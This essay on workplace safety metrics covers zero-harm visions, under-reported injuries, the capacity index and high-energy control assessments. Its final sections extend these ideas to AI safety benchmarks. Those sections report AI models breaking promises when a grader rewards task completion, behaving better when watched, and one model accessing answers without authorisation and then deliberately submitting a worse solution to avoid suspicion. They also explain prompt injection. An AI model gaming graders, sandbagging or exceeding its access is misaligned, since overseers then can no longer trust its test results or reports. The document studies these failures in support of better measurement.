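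In 2012 the US Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, examined safety incentive programmes. Dekker and Pitzer quote its summary. The Office distinguished programmes that reward low injury rates from those that reward particular behaviour, such as wearing protective equipment. Experts and industry officials told it that rewards for low rates may discourage reporting, as may drug and alcohol tests after an incident, and that open communication about safety may encourage reporting. But the Office found that "little research exists" on how any of these programmes affect reporting. Its findings are mostly informed opinion. They give reason to suspect that rate-based rewards discourage reporting, but they don't provide an estimate of how many injuries go unreported.

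Dekker and Pitzer also mention a survey of 16,000 workers that revealed widespread cynicism about zero visions. Cynical workers may well report less, but the result, as Dekker and Pitzer describe it, is about attitudes, not unreported injuries.

### Steering without an error signal

Even when a reported zero is accurate, it leaves a manager in the position that Dekker and Tooma call blind. Safety researchers know this as the regulator paradox. A regulator is anything that keeps a system near a desired state by correcting errors, as a thermostat does with room temperature. The better it works, the fewer errors there are to learn from.

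Such a manager can miss a large rise in risk. If a firm's expected injury rate rises from one every five years to one a year, perhaps because experienced staff have left, the firm still has a 37% chance of another year without an injury. Its record would then be the same as if nothing had changed.

The paradox arises when a company reaches zero, not when it aims for it. A company with a zero vision and thirty injuries a year still has plenty of errors to learn from. The paradox also applies to any rare outcome, whatever the company's slogan. It matters most when injury reporting is gamed. If workers stop reporting, managers learn as little as they would from a perfect record, but the errors continue. Kunz quotes a manager's evidence to the inquiry into Piper Alpha, the North Sea oil platform that exploded in 1988. The manager said he had known that all was well because "I never got a report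 that anything was wrong".

A zero commitment that covers only severe harm largely avoids this problem, as long as people still report near misses and minor injuries and nobody loses money when they do. If the commitment covers every scratch, somebody must investigate each one as a failure. Kunz describes a site where an employee tripped in a dry car park and sprained an ankle. The site's safety leader was told to write a "safe walking" procedure and train people in it, while hundreds of colleagues were doing highly hazardous work.

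### Why the injured worker gets the blame

The orange vest punished the person who was hurt. Dekker and colleagues think this kind of punishment stems from Christian ideas about suffering and salvation. Augustine, the fifth-century theologian, concluded from Genesis that people suffer because human beings freely made a bad choice, and that the punishment is just. Calvin adopted this view in the sixteenth century. The sociologist Max Weber later described a Protestant ethic in which hard work and success were signs of salvation. Even without the theology, people can still believe that good choices can abolish suffering, which implies that anyone who suffers must have chosen badly. A company that believes all injuries are avoidable will then ask an injured worker what he did wrong.

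Dekker and colleagues offer figures to show that safety work still concentrates on individuals. Investigators attributed 96% of American aviation accidents between 1999 and 2006 in large part to the flight crew. In Canada, inspectors gave more than two thirds of their citations for safety violations to workers rather than employers. The third figure they cite is evidence against the claim, because only 98 of the 360 articles in a review of patient safety research addressed the individual.

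None of these figures compares organisations that have a zero vision with organisations that don't. Dekker and colleagues present religion as only one of several possible origins of the zero vision, and an idea with religious roots can still be a good one. Believing that all injuries are avoidable leads to blaming workers only if one also believes that the workers could have avoided them. Sweden's Vision Zero for road traffic, for example, was adopted in 1997 with the aim that nobody should be killed or seriously injured on the roads. It places the final responsibility on those who design and run the road system, because drivers will always make mistakes.

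Companies often do add it, and the warehouse is an example. A company's response to an injury usually shows where it has put the responsibility. A company that warns or retrains the injured person has put the responsibility on the worker, while one that changes the equipment or the schedule has taken it on itself.

Dekker and colleagues propose a commitment to relieve the effects of suffering instead of abolishing its causes. They argue that some harm will remain even after a company has taken every precaution it knows it should. The company can respond with support, disclosure and forgiveness. Dekker and colleagues count "second victims" among those harmed, meaning workers who feel guilty about their involvement in an accident that hurt somebody else. Psychological first aid and follow-up can help them. Workers who receive support may also talk more freely about the pressures that led to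 the accident, which gives the company information it would otherwise lose.

Dekker and colleagues describe their proposal as a zero vision directed at the effects of suffering. This is humane, but it complements prevention and does not replace it. A company also has an interest in calling an injury unavoidable when a guard rail would have stopped it. The proposal also sets another zero that cannot be reached, because they compare the distress of second victims to post-traumatic stress, which they call incurable but manageable.

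### Twenty British builders

In *UK construction safety* (2017), Sherratt and Dainty tried to find out how companies with a zero vision perform. They took twenty of the largest British construction companies by turnover, used the companies' websites to decide which had adopted some form of zero commitment, and compared their accidents from 2011–12 to 2014–15. The figures below come from *Observations on Zero Harm, and the Management of Health & Safety in Construction* (2020), a critique by Neucom, a British firm of accident investigators.

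| | Zero firms | Other firms |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 9 | 11 |
| Deaths | 4 | 0 |
| Major or specified injuries | 214 | 135 |
| Deaths and such injuries per £1 billion of turnover | 7 | 6 |

"Major" and "specified" are legal categories for serious injuries, such as most fractures. These injuries were a good choice of measure because they are harder to hide than cuts. Sherratt and Dainty concluded that workers on large sites were marginally more likely to suffer such an injury under a contractor with a zero policy. They also found no evidence that firms with zero policies had improved more than the others.

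The difference is small enough to be chance. The rate at the zero firms was 7 ÷ 6, or 1.17 times the rate at the others. With 218 cases in one group and 135 in the other, an approximate 95% interval for that ratio is

e^(ln(7/6) ± 1.96 × √(1/218 + 1/135))

which runs from 0.94 to 1.45. The zero firms' true rate could thus have been 6% lower than the others' or 45% higher. Rounding adds to the uncertainty, because rates that round to 7 and 6 could be almost equal or differ by as much as 36%. The deaths add little. The rates imply that the zero firms had about 58% of the turnover, so if all the companies were equally dangerous, four independent deaths would all fall in the zero group about 11% of the time.

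The four deaths may not have been independent. Neucom infers that three of them happened at one company, Laing O'Rourke, in 2013 and 2014. If so, only two of the twenty companies had any deaths, and two companies picked at random would both be zero firms 19% of the time. After one of the deaths, a government inspector said the company had done nothing about a pattern of workers doing tasks without training or authorisation, which is bad practice under any theory of safety, with or without a zero vision.

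Turnover is a poor substitute for hours worked. A contractor that installs expensive machinery takes in more money per worker than one that lays bricks, so if both have the same injury rate per hour, the first will have fewer injuries per pound of turnover. The zero firms were also larger, with about 70% more turnover each (calculated from the published rates), and they may have taken on different kinds of project.

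Neucom objects most strongly to sorting firms by their websites. It quotes a safety director at a major contractor who called his company's zero harm policy "a form of window dressing for clients". Neucom argues that Laing O'Rourke did not practise zero harm on many sites, and moves its three deaths from the zero group to the other group, which changes the death count from 4 against 0 to 1 against 3. This correction is also unfair, because no zero vision could ever be shown to fail if serious safety failures proved that the company never really had one.

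The study is useful for judging what a public promise of zero is worth. Websites are a reasonable guide to that because outsiders see only the promise, but they are a bad guide to whether a well-run zero vision prevents injuries. If merely adopting the word "zero" cut serious injuries by a quarter, these figures would be surprising, unless the zero firms did more dangerous work.

Sherratt and Dainty urged caution about their results, but Dekker showed little. In a 2017 commentary quoted by Neucom, he wrote that they had done "pretty much everything possible" to control for other influences. A thread on a pilots' forum, *Face the Facts, Post Truth*, quotes him asking why the industry would keep an approach that "demonstrably puts their workers at greater risk of dying on the job". Four deaths are too few to demonstrate that, and the statistical objection that he and Tooma raised against injury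 comparisons four years later applies fully to this one. Earlier in 2017, according to Sherratt and Dainty, Dekker had also complained that researchers cannot isolate a zero commitment from everything else a company does, which is true of their study too.

The study of British firms does not fit Dekker's other evidence. He cites data on Finnish builders to argue that fewer recorded accidents go with more deaths, but Neucom points out that the British firms with a zero commitment had more recorded accidents and more deaths.

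Zwetsloot replied to Dekker and to Sherratt and Dainty in the same journal in 2017, in *Vision Zero: Promising Perspectives and Implementation Failures*. The title makes the same distinction as his paper with Leka and Kines, in which they argue that the vision is sound and that bad results come from applying it wrongly. They write that critics assume companies can pursue zero only by adding procedures, controlling behaviour more strictly or committing fraud, and that the critics would be right if this were so.

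This defence works only if people can recognise a wrong application before the injuries happen. The list of misuses makes that possible, because an outsider can find out whether a company pays bonuses for low counts, publishes its injury rate as proof of the vision or disciplines people who get hurt, all without knowing how many injuries it had. Sorting companies this way and comparing their serious injuries would be a fairer test of both sides, but nobody seems to have done it.

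### Zero in current policy

The European Union's strategic framework for health and safety at work for 2021 to 2027 takes a "Vision Zero" approach to work-related deaths. This is the narrow form of the promise, limited to an outcome that employers can hardly conceal. The safety profession uses the word more freely. According to a hostile post on SafetyRisk, zero has been the profession's global slogan since 2017, and a conference in Sydney endorsed it again.

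Construction Management's *Is it time to embrace 'Safety Differently'?* describes how Laing O'Rourke brought Dekker's ideas into its site policy. From 2015 the company concentrated on preventing deaths instead of all harm. The three deaths that Neucom discusses came before that change, so they are not evidence against it. The construction union UCATT objected to the change. Its regional secretary, Shaun Lee, told Construction Management that "small injuries are not small concerns for workers", who can lose significant pay because of them. A promise to prevent deaths does not cover a sprained back, and a company that narrows its promise in this way still has to show that it is trying to prevent such injuries.

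## Choosing other measures, for workplaces and for AI systems

A company that stops relying on its injury rate still needs a way to judge whether its work is safe. Dekker and Tooma propose a capacity index, a set of six measures of what an organisation does to make work go well. They pair each part of directors' due diligence duty with a capacity and suggest a first measure of that capacity.

| Capacity | Matching legal duty | First measure |
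|---|---|---|
| Know | Keep knowledge of health and safety up to date | Worker insights per million hours |
| Understand | Understand the operations and their risks | Learning reviews per million hours |
| Resource | Provide resources and processes to control risks | Capacity assessments per million hours |
| Monitor | Consider information about incidents, hazards and risks | Investigations of success per million hours |
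| Comply | Have processes for meeting legal duties | Legal compliance audits per million hours |
| Verify | Check that people provide and use those resources and processes | Percentage of worker insights closed out, per million hours |

Worker insights come from asking people how they do their jobs and what gets in the way. In a learning review, workers and technical experts compare the plan for a job with how people actually do it, whether or not anything has gone wrong. An investigation of success does the same for work that went well. The last measure is meant to show whether anyone acted on what the workers said.

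The index avoids some of the problems of injury rates. A firm with no injuries can still collect worker insights, so its managers have something to act on. The index also depends more on decisions than on luck.

But a percentage per million hours makes little sense, because a firm that acts on 80% of insights would score 80 after a million hours and 40 after two million, even if it still acted on 80%. Dekker and Tooma presumably meant a plain percentage. They also want to combine the six measures into one number but give no formula.

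### Counting meetings

The more serious problem is that the index counts activities. Drew Rae and David Provan, who work at Dekker's university, raise this objection in *Is a capacity index a good replacement for incident-count safety metrics?*, an episode of the podcast The Safety of Work. They agree with Dekker and Tooma about injury rates and like the idea of measuring capacity. But they argue that counting an activity doesn't measure capacity unless we already know that the activity produces it. Rae said that nobody had scientifically studied whether learning teams, the groups that carry out such reviews, help work go well. He also said that many accident reports describe earlier audits that missed the problem.

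Suppose two firms each work a million hours. One holds 20 learning reviews and fixes 15 hazards as a result, while the other holds 40 and fixes none. The second firm scores twice as high on "understand". The sixth measure might show that the second firm fixed nothing, but only if somebody checks what the firm counts as "closed out".

Dekker and Tooma concede that companies could manipulate some of these measures, just as they can injury rates. It might even be easier. A manager who fakes a low injury rate has to hide injuries that may come to light later, but a manager with a target of 40 learning reviews can hold 40 pointless meetings and report them truthfully.

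Dekker and Tooma call the index a work in progress and list measures to add later. They leave some of these undefined, such as a "Resiliscore". Others, a severity rate and a rate of significant events, would bring incident counts back into an index designed to replace them. Serious events are also rarer than recordable injuries, so these rates would vary even more by chance.

Provan suggests that a board record what its directors do to meet their legal duty, such as the sites they visit and the safeguards they check in person, and that the company assess the safety of its front-line work in some other way. This is sensible, because a director can meet every legal duty at a company where the scaffolding is unsound. The suggestion leaves open how to assess front-line work, and Rae would rather have no metrics than bad ones.

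Justifying the index as a measure of safety would require showing that firms with higher scores go on to have fewer deaths or serious injuries. Dekker and Tooma offer no such evidence.

### Counting safeguards

A rival measure, high-energy control assessment or HECA, comes closer to the work itself. Oguz Erkal and Hallowell (2023), in *Measuring & Monitoring Safety Performance With High-Energy Control Assessments*, define it as the share of high-energy hazards that have a "direct control":

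HECA = high-energy hazards with a direct control ÷ all high-energy hazards observed

A high-energy hazard carries more than 1,500 joules of physical energy. Above that level, the most likely result of contact is a serious injury or death. A 10-kilogram toolbox has about that much energy after falling 15 metres. A direct control must target the hazard and, when installed and used properly, remove the energy or reduce it below the threshold. It must also keep working if a worker makes a mistake. A machine guard can qualify, but training and warning signs cannot.

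In their worked example, a crew lifts a shelter over a pipeline. An observer finds nine high-energy hazards, five of them with direct controls. The crew has cut the power to nearby electric lines, for instance, but nothing keeps people away from the suspended load. The score is 5/9, or 56%. Unlike an injury rate, the assessment also shows what to fix. In this case, all four uncontrolled hazards needed a solid barrier.

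The measure produces data quickly. Oguz Erkal and Hallowell estimate that a company making 100 safety observations a month could collect more than 1,000 assessments a year. If 500 of 1,000 independent checks found a direct control, the 95% interval would run from about 47% to 53%. Checks on one site are not really independent, so the true interval would be wider. Even so, a firm of ordinary size could learn something within a year.

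An observer can inflate the score by overlooking hazards. Leaving two of the four uncontrolled hazards off the list would raise the crew's score from 56% to 71%. Oguz Erkal and Hallowell warn against using HECA to compare businesses, because comparisons tend to turn into incentives. Their briefing for directors, *Safety in the Boardroom* (2025), repeats the warning about targets and estimates that about 40% of life-threatening hazards lack direct controls even at leading companies.

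HECA also has some of the limits of personal safety measures. An assessor looks at the hazards facing a crew during a task, so a drilling rig could score well because its cranes and walkways had good safeguards, even while the cement at the bottom of the well was failing.

### Do firms with more safeguards have fewer serious injuries?

When Oguz Erkal and Hallowell introduced HECA, nobody had tested whether it predicts injuries. Bayona and colleagues, including Hallowell, have since tried to test this. Safety staff at the participating firms took a day's training, passed a test and then observed crews over three months in 2024, making 560 assessments. Of the 31 firms, 23 had usable scores, fewer than the 26 the researchers had calculated they needed. On average, 54% of high-energy hazards had a direct control, but the firms ranged from 17% to 92%.

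The researchers then compared these scores with injuries over the next four months. Each additional percentage point was associated with 3% fewer serious injuries and deaths per hour worked (p = 0.02). A ten-point difference was associated with about 26% fewer, with a 95% interval from almost no difference to 45% fewer.

This estimate is based on very few injuries. The 31 firms had 106 serious or fatal injuries in 22 months, so at an even pace they would have had about 19 in the four months that matter. The statistical model treats injuries as independent, but injuries at the same firm happen under the same managers and with the same equipment, so the interval probably understates the uncertainty.

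In some of the other results, better scores went with more injuries. Each additional point on HECA went with about 4% more injuries that put workers on restricted duties or moved them to another job. The researchers also used a 15-item checklist to score the safety briefings that crews hold before a job. The number of serious injuries afterwards was about 7% higher for each additional point. Bayona and colleagues suggest that firms with better briefings may report serious injuries more openly. That is possible, but if differences in reporting are large enough to reverse this result, they could also have produced the encouraging one.

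The study also does not show that the safeguards prevented the injuries, as the researchers acknowledge. Firms with low injury rates in the past already tended to have more safeguards, so good management might explain both. Still, a barrier between a worker and a suspended load could prevent a death in an obvious way that a count of learning reviews could not. HECA is therefore a better candidate than the capacity index for use alongside the injury rate, though the evidence does not yet justify replacing the injury rate with either.

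### Safety benchmarks for AI

Dekker does not seem to have written about measuring the safety of AI systems, but others have made similar arguments about them. The usual measure is a safety benchmark, a set of test prompts or tasks with a rule for scoring the responses. A benchmark might send a chatbot 1,000 requests for dangerous advice and measure the share it refuses. A benchmark is closer to a fire drill than to an injury rate, because it counts failures in a staged test rather than harm to people.

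*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks using ideas from safety engineering. Of these, 166 (79%) relied mainly or entirely on pass-or-fail rates. Only 36 distinguished between levels of harm, and only 14 of those gave a principled reason for their scale. Like the TRIR, a pass-or-fail rate ignores severity, so an insult and usable instructions for a weapon could each count as one failure.

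Yu and colleagues also found that 170 of the benchmarks tested only for known types of risk, and just two for risks that nobody had foreseen. A good score may therefore be weak evidence about other dangers. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the term "evaluation deception" for treating results from a narrow test as evidence of broader safety. Managers make the same mistake when they judge a refinery's explosion risk by its injury rate. A benchmark could become a decoy in Dekker's sense if developers worked on the score and neglected dangers it doesn't measure.

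A model can also pass a safety test because it lacks the ability to do the harm being tested for. Yu and colleagues note that GPT-2, an early language model, could not design a weapon, whereas a much more capable model might. A clean result for GPT-2 would be accurate, but a developer could not use it to judge the newer model.

Chance is a smaller problem for benchmarks than for injury rates because developers can easily run more tests. By the rule of three, a model with no failures in 1,000 test prompts could still have a true failure rate of up to 0.3%, or 3,000 failures in a million similar uses. With no failures in 100,000 prompts, the limit falls to 30 per million. A building firm would need a century to collect a hundred times as much evidence as it collects in a year. Developers often don't take advantage of this ability to run more tests, however. Yu and colleagues found that benchmarks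 typically report a single figure with no confidence interval.

The calculation holds only if the tests resemble real use. Running the same 1,000 prompts a hundred times does not produce 100,000 independent tests, and no number of single questions will show how a model behaves in a long conversation or when it can use other software. The frequency of each kind of request matters too. Suppose a model wrongly answers 2% of requests in each of two harmful categories, one making up 1% of all use and the other 0.01%. It will give 200 harmful answers per million uses in the first category and 2 in the second. Yu and colleagues recommend weighting benchmark results by how common each kind of request is. A rare category may still deserve more attention if its failures could kill people.

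### When the model responds to the test

An AI model can game a safety measure, for example by behaving better when it is being watched. On an oil rig, people may behave better when an inspector is watching, and managers can manipulate the records, but the well itself behaves the same either way.

The reason is how developers train models. In reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores a model's outputs, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A model may learn to do what its developers want, or to do whatever it predicts the grader will reward. Its behaviour looks the same either way when the grader rewards what the developers want.

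Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate them. They took versions of OpenAI's older o3 model from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. They then trained two copies of each version, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, a grader rewarded finishing the task while company leaders preferred honesty, and the other set reversed these preferences. They gave both copies coding tasks that could be completed only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

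| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward completion | Broke it when the grader was said to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. If a safety test obviously rewarded honesty, the late version would keep its promise about nine times in ten. That good score would be a poor guide to its behaviour on a job where it expected a reward for finishing. These percentages do not describe released products, which go through safety training.

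Højmark and colleagues did not simply tell the models what the grader wanted, partly because a capable model might recognise such a prompt as a test. In one of their examples, GPT-5.5, a later OpenAI model, treated a conflict between a grader and a user as a test and wrote the code in the user's preferred style. The researchers chose their examples by hand, so they show that this happens but not how often.

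AI researchers also have an advantage over researchers who study workplaces. In their experiment, Højmark and colleagues could compare two copies of one model that differed only in what the documents had taught them, whereas workplace researchers have no way to create two construction companies that differ only in whether they have a zero vision.

### Incidents that nobody notices

Developers and regulators can also count real incidents, such as an AI system leaking private data or deleting files without permission. This count is the closest equivalent to an injury rate, but it depends even more on detection, because an injured worker at least knows about the injury. Suppose a company's monitoring catches one incident in five and records 10 in a year. The true number is probably about 50. If the company then reduces the true number to 30 and improves its monitoring to catch half, it will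 record about 15, so its record will look worse although its system has become safer.

In *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research* (2025), a former ExxonMobil engineer discusses this problem for MIRI, a research institute that warns of catastrophe from advanced AI. Reliability engineers distinguish evident failures, which operators notice in normal use, from hidden ones. A driver soon notices a flat tyre but may not discover a flat spare until it is needed. The essay argues that if developers test a model for deception and then train it to pass the test, they may teach it to deceive without getting caught. The training would then turn an evident failure into a hidden one, much as injuries go unrecorded when a company punishes injured workers.

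The essay gives an argument and no experiment, but Højmark and colleagues cite a case from Anthropic's documentation for its model Claude Mythos, in which a model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task. The model then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks", so a count of suspiciously perfect scores would have missed it.

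A lack of known incidents can also make people careless. Willison's *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* discusses an essay by Johann Rehberger that applies Diane Vaughan's work on the Challenger disaster to AI. Companies that keep getting away with a risky practice may come to regard it as normal, as NASA did before the launch. The example is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an AI system will read, such as a web page. Willison worries that nobody will care about this weakness until it causes enough economic harm to make headlines.

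### Measuring the safeguards around a model

*The safety failures we are not instrumenting* recommends combining benchmark results with other evidence, including attacks by testers, realistic tests with software tools, past incidents and a statement of remaining risks. Outsiders would also need enough access to audit the system. No single number could then represent safety, though somebody would still have to weigh the evidence.

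*Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) proposes measuring how much safer a whole system becomes when an AI model is added as a check on people. Suppose a human inspector misses 10% of defects and a model misses 20%. If their errors are independent, together they miss only 2%. If the model misses every defect the inspector misses, they still miss 10%, and the inspector may become less careful because the model is there. A benchmark that tests the model alone would give the same result in all these cases.

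Hallowell's approach might also work for AI agents, which are models that can take actions as well as answer questions. An agent might have the power to delete files, spend money and write to customers. An assessor could list the dangerous powers and work out what share of them have a safeguard that holds even when the model makes a mistake. A backup that the agent has no permission to alter would count, but an instruction not to delete files would not, for the same reason that a warning sign does not count on a building site.

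Researchers would have to test such a score against later incidents, as Bayona and colleagues tried to do with injuries. The definition of a safeguard would also have to be stricter, because HECA only requires a direct control to work despite an unintentional mistake, and an AI agent may look for a way around it.
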